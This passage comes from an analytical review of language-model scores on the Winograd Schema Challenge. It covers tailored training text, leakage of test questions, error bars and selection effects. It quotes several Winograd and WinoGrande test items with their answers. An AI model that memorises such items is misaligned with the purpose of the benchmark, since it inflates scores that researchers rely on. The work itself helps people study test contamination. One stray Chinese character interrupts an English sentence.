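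### How large the lead was

A fairer comparison for the language models is a system that attempted all of WSC-273 without help. Emami, De La Cruz and colleagues described one in *A Knowledge Hunting Framework for Common Sense Reasoning* in October 2018, four months after Trinh and Le's paper. It searches the web for relevant text and applies fixed rules to the results to choose between the candidate answers. Both reviews by Kocijan and colleagues give its accuracy on the full set as 57.1%, or 156 of the 273 questions.

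Compared with the web-search system, Trinh and Le's lead falls from 11 points to 6.6, or 18 questions. Their single model trained on general text answered 154 questions correctly, slightly fewer than the web-search system. The lead therefore depends on combining many models or on using the STORIES documents.

Trinh and Le also left out an earlier result that may have been better than 52.8%. In 2016 Nicos Isaak and Loizos Michael reported that their system, which combined hand-written rules of thumb with existing language software, correctly answered 170 of 286 sentences (59.4%) from an older collection of Winograd schemas. If the two collections are equally hard, the fourteen language models were only about four points ahead. The 59.4% may overstate the system's ability, since the researchers could study the schemas while they built it, and Isaak's entry in the 2016 contest scored only 48.3%.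 But the system also answered 59% of the WinoFlexi questions correctly.

On pronoun disambiguation problems, a system based on knowledge bases may have outscored Trinh and Le's language models. In 2018, Johannes Fähndrich and colleagues built a graph for each question, using facts about its words from several knowledge bases. Their program placed markers on the pronoun, passed them along the links of the graph according to hand-written rules, and chose the candidate that collected the most markers. The 2020 review reports 74% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for Trinh and Le, but doesn't make clear whether the 74% was on PDP-60 or on the larger set of 122 problems.

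These results weaken the claim that language models had overtaken the older methods by a wide margin in 2018. They don't change the finding that a program could do as well or better on WSC-273 without hand-written rules, a knowledge base or web search. The older systems also left more room for human judgement, because researchers chose the features, the rules and often the questions. Kocijan and colleagues point out that results that rely on a search engine are also hard to reproduce, because the search results change.

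### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Scores on WSC-273 rose quickly over the next two years. The figures in this table come from the two reviews. "Further training" means training on pronoun questions with known answers after the model had learned from ordinary text.

| System | Year | Further training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen LSTM models | 2018 | none | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | none | 70.7% |
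| BERT | 2019 | passages with hidden nouns; Rahman and Ng's questions | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | none | 88.3% |

The rows without further training are most comparable to the 2018 result. OpenAI tested GPT-2 with Trinh and Le's substitution method, and this single model got 19 more answers right than their ensemble of fourteen. GPT-3, its much larger successor, got 241 right, 67 more than the 2018 ensemble. Trinh and Le had predicted that their technique would be "a strong building block for future systems", and in this respect they were right. But GPT-3's score is not evidence that the 2018 models had a good grasp of common sense, since those models got 99 of the 273 questions wrong.

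BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides of the gap. Vid Kocijan and colleagues first trained BERT further on 2.4 million Wikipedia passages. Each passage used a noun more than once, with a later use hidden, and BERT had to choose which noun belonged in the gap. They then trained it on Rahman and Ng's questions. It scored 72.5% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, only five questions better than GPT-2.

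The jump to 90.1% came later in 2019, when Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande, the large crowdsourced set. The 2020 review takes this as a sign of how much additional training data can help. But the base model had also changed, so the two figures alone do not show how much of the gain came from WinoGrande. The RoBERTa model was also trained on thousands of similar questions, whereas Trinh and Le's models were given none with their answers.

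Knowledge from outside the model could still improve the results. In 2019, Ashok Prakash and colleagues combined LSTM language models with sentences from the web that described similar situations. They reached 71.1% on WSC-273, slightly above GPT-2, although LSTMs are an older type of network. Zhi-Xiu Ye and colleagues used ConceptNet to choose the words that BERT had to fill in during training, and reached 75.5%. Both groups used the older sources of knowledge to support a language model rather than replace it.

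Scores also depended on the form of the question. In 2018 GLUE, a widely used group of language tests, included Winograd questions in a new form. The program read the councilmen sentence, for example, and had to decide whether it followed that the demonstrators feared violence. Systems based on BERT did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer. When Kocijan and colleagues turned the items back into a choice between two candidates, their BERT model scored 74.7%. A low score in the GLUE format was therefore poor evidence that a model lacked the necessary knowledge.

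By 2020 the best scores on WSC-273 were close to human scores. Bender's participants had averaged 92% on a similar list. The 2022 history also cites a human score of 86.5% on WSC-273 itself, but calls it anomalously low and notes that the researchers who reported it did not describe their method. WinoGrande remained harder for a little longer, with RoBERTa scoring 79.1% and GPT-3 77.7%, compared with 94% for people. In 2021 UNICORN, a system trained on several commonsense tests, reached 91.3%.

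### Scores in early 2025 and flawed questions

Once scores on a test level off at around 90 to 95%, developers tend to blame the remaining errors on faulty questions and move on to harder tests. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked whether this was justified for fifteen older tests, including the Winograd Schema Challenge. They gave 200 Winograd questions to several leading models and inspected every question at least one model got wrong. They removed five badly written questions and found no wrong answers in the answer key.

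They then counted the errors that 24 models, all current in January 2025, made on the remaining 195 questions. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | Anthropic | 3 | 98.5% |
| o1 (high setting) | OpenAI | 5 | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o (November version) | OpenAI | 12 | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 22 | 88.7% |
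| Mistral Small | Mistral | 39 | 80.0% |

The average was 15 errors, or about 92% accuracy, the same as the average for Bender's human participants. The best models did clearly better than that, and stronger models have since replaced all of them. Each model read the question with its two possible answers and could reason in writing before choosing one, whereas Trinh and Le's 2018 models only supplied probabilities for two sentences. The difference between 63.7% and 98.5% therefore reflects both better models and a change in how researchers posed the question.

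Faulty questions caused few of the models' remaining errors. Removing the five bad ones only reduced the average number of errors from 16.6 to 15.0. By contrast, about three-quarters of the errors on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, came from faults in the test. Vendrow and colleagues warn that their check could miss a flawed question if every model agreed with the answer key. But if the rest of WSC-273 is of similar quality, it contains about seven bad questions, far too few to account for the 99 that Trinh and Le's ensemble got wrong.

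Some of the remaining errors are on questions that people find very easy. In one, stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea because "it" got full of ink, and most of the 24 models answered that "it" was the pen. In another, John can't see the stage with Billy in front of him because "he" is so short, and nine models chose Billy. Ten models answered that a person who carries a newspaper over a backpack in the rain is trying to keep the newspaper dry.

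WinoGrande has more serious flaws, as examples in the 2022 history show. One question says that a doctor diagnosed Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and asks which of them had terrible nerves recently. The association between "anxiety" and "nerves" is enough to answer it. Another mentions square tablecloths and round tables, then asks which were square. A third, which is hard to follow, says that George preferred knives to guns for a duel because one of the two weapons "could partially injure" the duellists. These examples come from the version of WinoGrande that its creators had filtered to remove easy clues.

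## Checking what the models had been given

Trinh and Le wrote that their models beat the earlier systems "without using expensive annotated knowledge bases or hand-engineered features". They also called the method unsupervised, which in machine learning normally means only that nobody gave the system the right answers during training. A reader could take all this to mean that the models came to the test with no special preparation. That is a stronger claim, so it helps to separate four things the wording might cover:

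- The models did not learn from questions with labelled answers.
- They did not use a knowledge base.
- Nobody designed features for them.
- Nobody tailored their training to this test.

The first three statements are true of every model in the paper. The last is true of the ten-model ensemble that scored 61.5% on WSC-273, but not of the fourteen-model ensemble that scored 63.7%.

### Text without answers, facts or features

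The ten models learned from four collections of text:

- LM-1-Billion, a standard collection of about a billion words of news
- CommonCrawl, a huge archive of web pages, of which the models had read about 10 billion words when Trinh and Le tested them
- Gutenberg, a library of books that are mostly out of copyright
- the reading passages from SQuAD, a Stanford test of reading comprehension

SQuAD also contains questions and answers, but Trinh and Le used only its passages. They decided when to stop training by checking how well each model predicted text held back from the same collection, so this decision didn't depend on Winograd answers either.

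People wrote this text for other people, not machines, so none of it is a knowledge base. But it contains a great deal of human knowledge, and Trinh and Le relied on that. The models had nothing like the nearly 70,000 features in Rahman and Ng's system. People designed the networks, the substitution of candidates for the pronoun and the scoring rules, but none of these contains information about trophies or suitcases.

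### How Trinh and Le built STORIES

The other four models in the ensemble of fourteen learned from a fifth collection, which Trinh and Le assembled with the test questions in front of them. They gave every CommonCrawl document a score for its similarity to the questions:

Similarity = [F₁(1) + 2 × F₁(2) + 3 × F₁(3) + 4 × F₁(4)] ÷ 10

F₁(n) measures how much the document and the questions overlap in sequences of n words. It is usually defined as the harmonic mean of two proportions: the share of the document's sequences that occur in the questions, and the share of the questions' sequences that occur in the document. The formula gives longer sequences more weight because sharing "because he was so" is stronger evidence of similarity than sharing "he". For example, a document with invented F₁ values of 0.25, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.005 for sequences of one to four words has a similarity of (0.25 +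 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.02) ÷ 10, or 0.053.

Trinh and Le kept the top 0.1% of documents, nearly a million, and named the collection STORIES because most were narratives with long chains of events. The highest-ranked document scored 0.083, where a perfect match would score 1. They print an extract from it, in which a boy in the novel *Black Beauty* whips a pony that refuses to jump a gate. The extract is full of pronouns that could refer to the boy or the pony, but it isn't a Winograd question.

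The low top score shows that no document in STORIES consisted mainly of test questions, but documents could still have contained some. If a thousand-word web page quoted one fifteen-word question in full and matched it nowhere else, its similarity to that question would be only about 0.03, because all the unmatched text lowers the score.

### What STORIES added

| System | Without STORIES | With STORIES | Extra right answers |
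|---|---|---|---|
| One character-level model | 51.3% | 57.9% | 18 |
| One word-level model | 56.4% | 62.6% | 17 |
| Ensemble | 61.5% (ten models) | 63.7% (fourteen models) | 6 |

Training on STORIES made a large difference for single models. The word-level model's lead over Liu and colleagues' system grew from 10 questions to 27. The ensemble gained much less, because它 was already about 24 questions ahead without STORIES. Tailoring the text therefore accounts for most of the single model's lead but little of the ensemble's headline lead over Liu and colleagues' 52.8%.

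It is harder to tell why STORIES helped. Its documents were closer to the test questions than CommonCrawl as a whole, but they were also more narrative and probably cleaner, since Trinh and Le found that many of the lowest-ranked CommonCrawl documents were unintelligible. When they ranked the five collections by the accuracy of models trained on each alone, STORIES came first, followed by Gutenberg, SQuAD, CommonCrawl and LM-1-Billion. Nobody had chosen the Gutenberg books for their resemblance to Winograd questions, so their second place suggests that connected stories are useful in themselves. The sentences in LM-1-Billion are shuffled, so a model can't learn from them how one event leads to another across sentences. But the collections also differ in size and subject, and the ranking can't separate these influences.

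The diversity of the training text also mattered. Trinh and Le trained the same ten designs on each collection separately, and none of these ensembles, including the one trained on STORIES, did as well as the original ten models with their mixture of sources.

Trinh and Le defended the use of STORIES by arguing that the selection used the questions but not their answers, so it gave the models no supervision. They added that earlier systems had also gathered material after seeing the questions.

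Both points are correct. The two systems that Trinh and Le cite here, Rahman and Ng's and Sharma and colleagues', queried a search engine for each question. But neither is the 52.8% system with which Trinh and Le compare their results. The methods also differ in practice, since a program can search the web for each new question, whereas repeating Trinh and Le's procedure for new questions would require filtering CommonCrawl again and training new models.

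They might not have needed to repeat it. If STORIES worked because it was full of clear narratives, the models would have done just as well on new questions. STORIES was also the best single collection for PDP-122, the larger set of pronoun problems. That would support this explanation if the selection had used only Winograd questions, but the paper describes the source only as questions from "commonsense reasoning tasks." Trinh and Le could have settled this by selecting documents with half of the schemas and testing the models on the other half, but they report no such experiment.

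*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) shows that this kind of selection can help even without copied test questions. The researchers filtered training text to resemble the questions and answer options of current tests, again without marking the right answers. Models trained on the filtered text did better than models trained on a random sample. When the researchers removed documents that overlapped with the test questions, accuracy changed by no more than it normally varies between training runs. This makes it more plausible that the STORIES result did not come from copied questions. The result was still tailored to the test, because the STORIES researchers used the test to choose the text.

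### Whether the tailoring was necessary

GPT-2 is a useful comparison because OpenAI deliberately avoided a collection like STORIES. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) that they regarded Trinh and Le's selection as a pragmatic way to improve results on one task, but didn't want to assume in advance which tasks their model would face. They instead built WebText, a collection of about eight million documents, from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three points of approval. When it announced the model, OpenAI called this approach "zero-shot", meaning that it had not trained GPT-2 on data specific to any of the tests.

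The largest GPT-2 scored 70.7%, which shows that a language model could pass 63.7% without tailored text. But GPT-2 differed from the 2018 models in both its network and its training text, so its score can't show what those models would have done without STORIES. The smallest GPT-2 is a closer comparison. In Trichelair and colleagues' test, it answered 168 questions correctly with partial scoring, as many as the ten LSTMs together and three fewer than the single word-level model trained on STORIES.

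Another system from 2019 used even less text. Kocijan and colleagues list a neural system by Shuohang Wang and colleagues that learned only from Gutenberg and LM-1-Billion, two of the collections that Trinh and Le had used. It scored 62.4% on WSC-273, within about four questions of the 2018 record, and 78.3% on the pronoun problems. It wasn't an ordinary language model, and researchers usually design the training objectives for such systems with pronouns in mind, but nobody had picked its text to match the questions.

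For a claim about what general text alone can teach a model, then, the right figure from Trinh and Le's paper is 61.5%.

### Test questions in the training text

Tailoring is deliberate, but leakage, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training text, can happen without anyone noticing. Davis put his collection on the web years before 2018, and articles about AI repeatedly quote its best-known examples, often with the answers.

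Leakage can raise scores. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately added test questions to training text, and concludes that models memorise and use this material. The effect can fade, or even reverse, if the model is then trained on enough other text.

Winograd questions are unusual, though, because a copy of the question doesn't contain the answer. A model trained on "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" may have learned to give "too big" a high probability at the end of that sentence. But partial scoring replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and compares the probability of the ending in each case. Because the copy has only "it" in that position, training on it wouldn't obviously favor either candidate. A page that also explains that the trophy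 is too big does reveal the answer.

Trinh and Le found one case of leakage themselves. When they ranked the CommonCrawl documents by similarity, an extremely high-ranked one contained part of PDP-122, and they removed it. They were more careful than most researchers at the time. But their method was suited to finding pages made up of test questions, and it could easily miss an article that quoted one or two. They don't report searching for each of the 273 Winograd questions separately.

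According to the list of models in their appendix, only two of the ten models behind the 61.5% were trained on CommonCrawl. The other eight were trained on news, books or SQuAD passages, where Winograd questions are much less likely to appear, so leakage is a poor explanation for that score. Leakage is a more serious possibility for the four STORIES models, because a search for documents that share word sequences with the questions will also tend to find documents that quote the questions.

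### What the overlap did for GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI searched GPT-2's training data more thoroughly. Radford and colleagues stored every eight-word sequence in WebText in a compact index and looked up the sequences in each test. Only ten Winograd schemas had a match. Two of the matches were accidental, and one of the remaining eight schemas appeared in a context that revealed the answer. Since a schema has two questions, that schema could have added at most two right answers to GPT-2's score, which was 19 questions above Trinh and Le's.

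GPT-3 had a much larger problem with overlap between the test and its training text. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI tried to remove the overlapping text before training, but a bug left some of it in place, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The researchers instead flagged every test question that shared a thirteen-word sequence with the training text, or that appeared there in full if it was shorter than thirteen words. This flagged 45% of the Winograd questions. The researchers inspected the matches and found 132 schemas in the training text, though in a different format from the test.

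GPT-3's accuracy was only 2.6% lower on the unflagged questions than on the full set. With only about 150 unflagged questions, that difference is roughly four answers, which could easily be chance. OpenAI nevertheless marked the 88.3% result with an asterisk.

The GPT-3 researchers acknowledge that flagged and unflagged questions may differ in difficulty, which weakens any comparison between them. For instance, people may quote the clearest examples most often, and a model could do better on those without having memorised anything. They therefore looked at smaller models, which have less capacity to memorise. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, a model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop on the unflagged questions, so the researchers suspected that the flagged ones were simply easier.

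### Sentences that resemble the questions

Besides exact copies, training text can contain sentences that describe a similar situation in different words. Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) searched for these in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*. For each question, they picked out the phrase that describes the main event and the phrase attached to the pronoun, such as "couldn't lift" and "was so heavy". They then looked for sentences in the training text that contained both phrases, in that order and close together, and scored each match with a standard search-engine formula that gives more weight to rare words. A sentence about a box that the writer "couldn't even lift" because it was so heavy scored 26.5, compared with 43 for an exact copy of the question.

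They applied this to BERT and RoBERTa after further training on pronoun questions. The numbers of right answers here follow from their percentages:

| Model | Questions with a match | Questions without a match |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42 of 53 (79.2%) | 153 of 220 (69.5%) |
| RoBERTa | 231 of 252 (91.7%) | 18 of 21 (85.7%) |

Emami and colleagues mark both differences as statistically significant, but the counts don't support this. If matches made no difference, a gap as large as BERT's would still arise by chance about one time in six, and one as large as RoBERTa's about one time in three. One more right answer among the 21 unmatched questions would have nearly eliminated RoBERTa's gap. Both models also did somewhat better on matched questions in WinoGrande and in Rahman and Ng's collection. This consistency suggests that overlap may help a little, but the size of the effect on WSC-273 can't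 be reliably estimated from this study.

RoBERTa's figures have another problem, because the model was trained on many of the test questions together with their answers. Its original training text included STORIES, so one would expect many matches there, but Emami and colleagues also searched the questions used for its further training. These came from WNLI, the version of the Winograd test in the GLUE collection, and Kocijan and colleagues report that the training part of WNLI overlaps heavily with WSC-273. This is much more direct leakage than a match on a stray web page. BERT's further training on Rahman and Ng's questions raises the same concern on a smaller scale, because six of those questions reappear in WSC-273 in very similar form.

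Exact copies seemed to help least. RoBERTa's accuracy was 2.6 points lower on the questions with the highest match scores than on the rest. Emami and colleagues suggest that a copied question is as ambiguous in the training text as in the test, whereas a sentence saying that Tom couldn't lift Melissa because "she" was so heavy makes clear that Melissa is the heavy one.

It isn't clear what should count as leakage. A model that learns from many such sentences that heavy things are hard to lift has learned some common sense, and reading is a legitimate way to learn it. It has learned much less if it has stored one particular sentence and matches the question to it. Overlap counts can't distinguish these cases. But Emami and colleagues found that the models remained well above chance on questions without any match, so retrieving similar sentences can't explain all of their performance.

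### Leakage since 2020

Later collections of web text contain far more of the Winograd test. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four large collections for questions from 82 test sets. It found 58.2% of the Winograd questions in one collection, RedPajama, and around 30% in another, The Pile. These figures are upper limits on exact copying, because a question counted as found if all its parts appeared anywhere in the same document. None of the four collections contained any of the WinoGrande test questions.

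That search did not cover WinoGrande's validation set, the 1,267 questions that most researchers use because their answers are public. In 2025, Gevers and colleagues found none of these questions in The Pile and 22 in RedPajama, each appearing once, in an academic paper. Meta trained its first LLaMA models on text similar to RedPajama, so they tested four sizes of LLaMA and found no significant advantage on the 22 questions for any of them. With so few questions, the test could only have detected a large advantage, and the result for one model fell just short of significance. But even if a model had memorised all 22 answers, this could have raised its score by at most 1.7 points.

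The finding doesn't apply to WSC-273. Gevers and colleagues treated it as a set the models had probably seen, and every model they tested did better on a sample of it than on the WinoGrande questions. The largest LLaMA 2 model, for example, answered 88% of the Winograd sample correctly and 79% of a WinoGrande test sample. Leakage may partly explain the gap, although the Winograd questions could also be easier. A recent model's high score on WSC-273 is therefore weaker evidence than the same score would have been in 2018.

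### How to run the check

Anyone who wants to know what a model had been given before a test can proceed as follows:

1. List all the text the model learned from, including any questions used for further training. For each source, record whether it contained labelled answers and whether anyone chose it after looking at the test.
2. Report the score of a version that did without the tailored material. If the material helped, compare it with a random sample of equally clean text of the same kind.
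3. Search the training text for every test question. Ignore capitals and punctuation, and look for shared sequences of about 8 to 13 words. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index that makes exact searches of this kind possible across very large web collections. The search should cover recent text, since tests leak over time: the researchers found none of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems in two older collections, but 10% of them in web pages from January 2025.
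4. Read the matches, and separate accidental phrases, questions without answers and questions with answers. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), researchers found that the training text of the open model OLMo contained much of the source material for ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, but few of the test items themselves.
5. Compare the model's accuracy on matched and unmatched questions, giving the number of questions in each group. Repeat the comparison with a much smaller model, to see whether the matched questions are simply easier.
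6. If the training text is secret, write new questions and keep them off the web. Methods that infer from a model's behaviour whether it has seen a question are a poor substitute. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026), such methods worked almost perfectly on questions that had occurred many times in the training text, but poorly on those that had occurred only a few times.
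7. Where a question has a twin, test that too. The researchers behind *Hubble* (2025) inserted WinoGrande questions into a model's training text and then tested it on near-identical versions with the opposite answer. A model that has only memorised the original answer should get the twin wrong.

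## Checking whether luck or selection could explain the gain

A score can be misleading even when the training text is clean. WSC-273 is small, so a system may do well because those particular questions happen to suit it. The risk grows if researchers try many versions of a system on the same questions and report only the best result, because the top score is often partly due to luck.

### The error margin of 63.7%

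Trinh and Le's 63.7% is 174 right answers out of 273. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary collection. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one such sample to another. If p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions:

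Standard error = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n] = √[0.637 × 0.363 ÷ 273] = 0.029

95% interval = 0.637 ± 1.96 × 0.029 = 0.580 to 0.694

If people kept writing sets of 273 similar questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the ensemble's true accuracy on schemas of the kind that Davis and a few others write. The interval does not apply to the ensemble's accuracy on pronouns in ordinary prose.

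Luck is a very poor explanation for the ensemble's score. A program that guessed on all 273 questions would get 136.5 right on average, with a standard deviation of √273 ÷ 2, or about 8.3. The ensemble got 174 right, which is 37.5 questions, or 4.5 standard deviations, above that average. A guesser would do at least that well about three times in a million.

These calculations treat the questions as unrelated, but WSC-273 consists of 135 pairs and one group of three. Miller shows that related questions can make the standard error much larger, by up to three times in one reading test with many questions per passage. With pairs, the standard error could grow by at most about 1.4 times, if the ensemble always got both questions right or both wrong. Even then, the ensemble's score would be more than three standard deviations above chance. The standard error could also shrink, because a system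 that ignores the special word gets one question right in each pair and so scores close to 50% every time.

### How secure the leads were

Comparing two systems adds the uncertainty of the second score to that of the first. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the lead is:

Standard error of the lead = √[(standard error of A)² + (standard error of B)²]

The standard error of the difference between the ensemble and the 52.8% system is √(2.9² + 3.0²), or 4.2 points. The ensemble's 11-point lead is therefore 2.6 standard errors. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good systems would show a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

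| Comparison | Right answers | Lead in points | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen models and Liu and colleagues | 174 and 144 | 11.0 | 2.6 |
| Fourteen models and the web-search system | 174 and 156 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Ten models and Liu and colleagues | 168 and 144 | 8.8 | 2.1 |
| Ten models and the web-search system | 168 and 156 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| One word-level model, general text, and Liu and colleagues | 154 and 144 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
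| Five models and Liu and colleagues, PDP-60 | 42 and 40 | 3.3 | 0.4 |

Only the two ensembles' leads over Liu and colleagues pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the fourteen-model ensemble and the web-search system were equally good, a gap of 18 questions or more would occur about one time in nine. Trinh and Le also claimed that their single models beat an earlier system by a large margin on WSC-273, but the word-level model led by less than one standard error, and the character-level model, at 51.3%, scored slightly lower than that system.

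The 57.1% for the web-search system is partly an estimate. *A Knowledge Hunting Framework for Common Sense Reasoning* reports that the system got 119 questions right and found no evidence on 74. The researchers assumed that guessing would get half of those 74 right, which adds 37 and gives 156. Giving each of the 74 a fixed half mark removes the random variation from guessing and raises the ensemble's lead from 1.6 standard errors to 1.7, which is still short of the threshold.

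### Why a paired test would be better

The calculation above ignores that both systems answered the same questions. If some questions are easy for every system and others hard, the two scores share much of their variation, which cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller therefore recommends comparing systems question by question.

In a paired test, only the questions on which the systems disagree affect the lead. If there are d of them, the standard error of the lead, counted in questions, is:

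Standard error of the lead = √[d − (lead² ÷ n)]

The ensemble's lead of 18 over the web-search system could have come about in many ways. These splits are invented:

| Disagreements | Only the ensemble right | Only the web-search system right | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 39 | 21 | 2.3 |
| 84 | 51 | 33 | 2.0 |
| 130 | 74 | 56 | 1.6 |

The last row is roughly what one would expect if the two systems' successes were unrelated. The ensemble's lead would be significant if their answers differed on no more than about 84 questions. Miller expects scores to be correlated even between unrelated models, which would mean fewer differing answers and make the lead more likely to be significant. But one of these systems compares probabilities and the other searches for similar sentences, so they may get different questions wrong.

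The test requires each system's result on each question, not just percentages. Trichelair and colleagues ran both systems using code their makers had released, so they could have compiled these results, but they published only totals.

### The best of ten guessers

Trichelair and colleagues warned that a score above chance on WSC-273 "could be the result of a lucky draw". They calculated how easily someone could get such a score by trying several systems that know nothing:

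1. The chance that one guesser gets more than 150 questions right, or about 55%, is 1 minus the chance of getting 150 or fewer. This comes to about 0.045.
2. The chance that one guesser fails to do so is 0.955.
3. The chance that ten independent guessers all fail is 0.955 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.63.
4. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.63 = 0.37.

A researcher who tests ten systems that guess at random and reports only the best therefore has more than a one-in-three chance of getting a score above 55%. Ruan, Zhu and colleagues (2019) repeated this warning in *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge* because they put the best earlier single-model results at around 55%.

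The warning is serious for scores in that range. Trinh and Le's word-level model got 154 right after training on general text. A single guesser would do at least as well about 2% of the time, and the best of ten guessers about 18% of the time. But even the best of 1,000 guessers would have only about a 0.3% chance of reaching the headline score of 174, and the 171 scored by the single model trained on STORIES is nearly as hard to reach by guessing.

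Selection can also inflate the scores of models that have some ability, which the guesser calculation doesn't account for. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 58% and make unrelated errors. On average, the best of them would score about 62.6% on WSC-273, 4.6 points above its true accuracy. Real models that learn from similar text share many errors, so the effect would be smaller. But picking the best of several versions could plausibly produce a good part of a 6.6-point lead, even though it could not lift a guesser to 63.7%.

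### Choices made on the test questions

Researchers usually guard against selection by settling their choices on a development set, a separate group of questions, before they run the test. Trinh and Le had several choices to make. They had 62 development questions for the pronoun problems but describe none for WSC-273.

"A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning" used full scoring on PDP-60 and partial scoring on WSC-273, in each case the rule that had done better in its single-model results. If two rules are equally good and their errors are unrelated, picking the better result on WSC-273 adds about 1.7 percentage points on average by chance.

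Using partial scoring for WSC-273 is easy to accept, because it removes the penalty for rare nouns and the first GPT paper used an equivalent rule. Using full scoring for PDP-60 is harder to defend. Trinh and Le attribute its advantage there to the test's very small size, which in effect means chance, yet their 70.0% depends on that rule. They don't give the ensemble's score under partial scoring, but their word-level model got four fewer questions right when they switched to it. Losing three would have put the ensemble behind Liu and colleagues' system, which scored 66.7%. The 70.0% has a 95% interval of about 58% to 82%, so it is well above the 45% expected from guessing but can't show that the ensemble is better than that system.

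Trinh and Le also had to choose which models to combine. They trained ten models on each of the five text collections, and those fifty models can form more than ten billion groups of ten. They don't explain how they chose the models, or why three of the four STORIES models they added were word-level, the kind that had scored higher on that collection. They mention using cross-validation (repeatedly holding back part of the data as a check) to decide which parts of a trained model to reuse on a new collection. They don't say whether the data were ordinary text or test questions.

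Nothing in the paper shows that Trinh and Le searched through ensembles for the best score, and some details suggest they didn't. Their ten-model ensemble keeps all five models used on PDP-60 and includes two trained on LM-1-Billion, the text collection that ranked last. Still, readers can't tell how many combinations Trinh and Le tried.

Selection also affected the results that Trinh and Le compared theirs with. The 52.8% on WSC-273 is the highest score among twelve versions that Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested in *Combing Context and Commonsense Knowledge Through Neural Networks*. The lowest was 48.7%, so the versions got between 133 and 144 answers right, all within one standard deviation of guessing. Because Trinh and Le compared their result with the highest score, selection probably made their lead over this system look smaller than it was. The 66.7% on PDP-60 was also the best of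 thirty combinations of text, knowledge and method that Liu and colleagues reported.

The web-search team was more careful. They considered it "inappropriate" to adjust their system's weights on WSC-273, so they chose the weights by judgement and checked them on Rahman and Ng's questions. They also used those questions to tune the filter that removes irrelevant search terms. However, they ran four automatic versions on WSC-273, and 57.1% was the highest of the four scores.

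Selection on the test continued after 2018. Ruan and colleagues trained BERT on Rahman and Ng's questions, after removing four that overlapped with WSC-273, and tried different ways of adding grammatical information. They list fourteen settings with scores between 58.2% and 71.1%, all measured on WSC-273, and announced 71.1% as the new record. The larger BERT without grammatical information scored 68.1%, a difference of eight questions and less than one standard error. The setting that scored 71.1% was also the best one for the smaller BERT, which is evidence in its favour.

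Later models provide better evidence that the 2018 gain was real. The smallest GPT-2 equalled the ten-model ensemble, and GPT-3's score is about seven standard errors above the 2018 record. Luck in training or choosing Trinh and Le's models can't explain these later results. But all of these models were tested on the same 273 questions, which may still favour language models.

### Whether the test was too small

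Trichelair and colleagues called the test's size, and the lack of separate questions for training and tuning, its main drawback. Kocijan and colleagues replied in their 2022 history that 100 questions are "more than adequate" for the challenge's purpose, which was to separate people, who score around 95%, from the programs of 2011, which scored little better than 50%. If a program gets 50 out of 100, they reject the idea that its true accuracy is 95% with a confidence of about 1 − 10⁻³⁶. They accepted that a sample of 100 would be small for an election poll, where the percentages are close together and one wants a precision of two or three points.

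They are right about the question they had in mind, which was whether a program had reached human level. Trinh and Le's ensemble clearly had not, since the top of its interval on 273 questions is 69%. But the argument doesn't cover comparisons between two mediocre programs, which is what researchers mostly used the test for in 2018. With 100 questions, one program would need to lead another by about 13 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. If the true accuracies were 63.7% and 57.1%, researchers would need about 860 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

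Even without training on Winograd schemas, Trinh and Le had to choose a scoring rule and a group of models, and a few dozen spare schemas would have let them do so without using the test. Kocijan and colleagues also saw no need for a training set, because there is no point in teaching a program to solve Winograd schemas in particular, but this doesn't answer the complaint about tuning. They do concede that about 100 schemas are too few to cover the many areas of common sense that an intelligent program ought to have.

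WinoGrande's 1,267 validation questions reduce the margin of error to about 2 points either way for a model that scores 80%. Small sets still make it hard to rank the highest-scoring models. In Vendrow and colleagues' 2025 test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 differed by two errors, which is far too small a gap to show which model is better.

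## Testing whether word association or a preferred candidate explains the answers

Trinh and Le's fourteen models gave 174 right answers on WSC-273, more than luck would explain, but they may have done so without using knowledge of the world. They might have picked whichever candidate goes better with the words around the pronoun, or favoured certain candidates for reasons unrelated to the situation in the sentence. Trinh and Le offered evidence that the models relied on the right clue. Other researchers then tested directly for word association and preferred candidates.

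### How much the special word mattered

The special word decides the correct answer, so Trinh and Le asked whether it also decided the models' answers. For each word that the models scored, they calculated a ratio:

qₜ = P(wₜ | earlier words, with the right candidate) ÷ P(wₜ | earlier words, with the wrong candidate)

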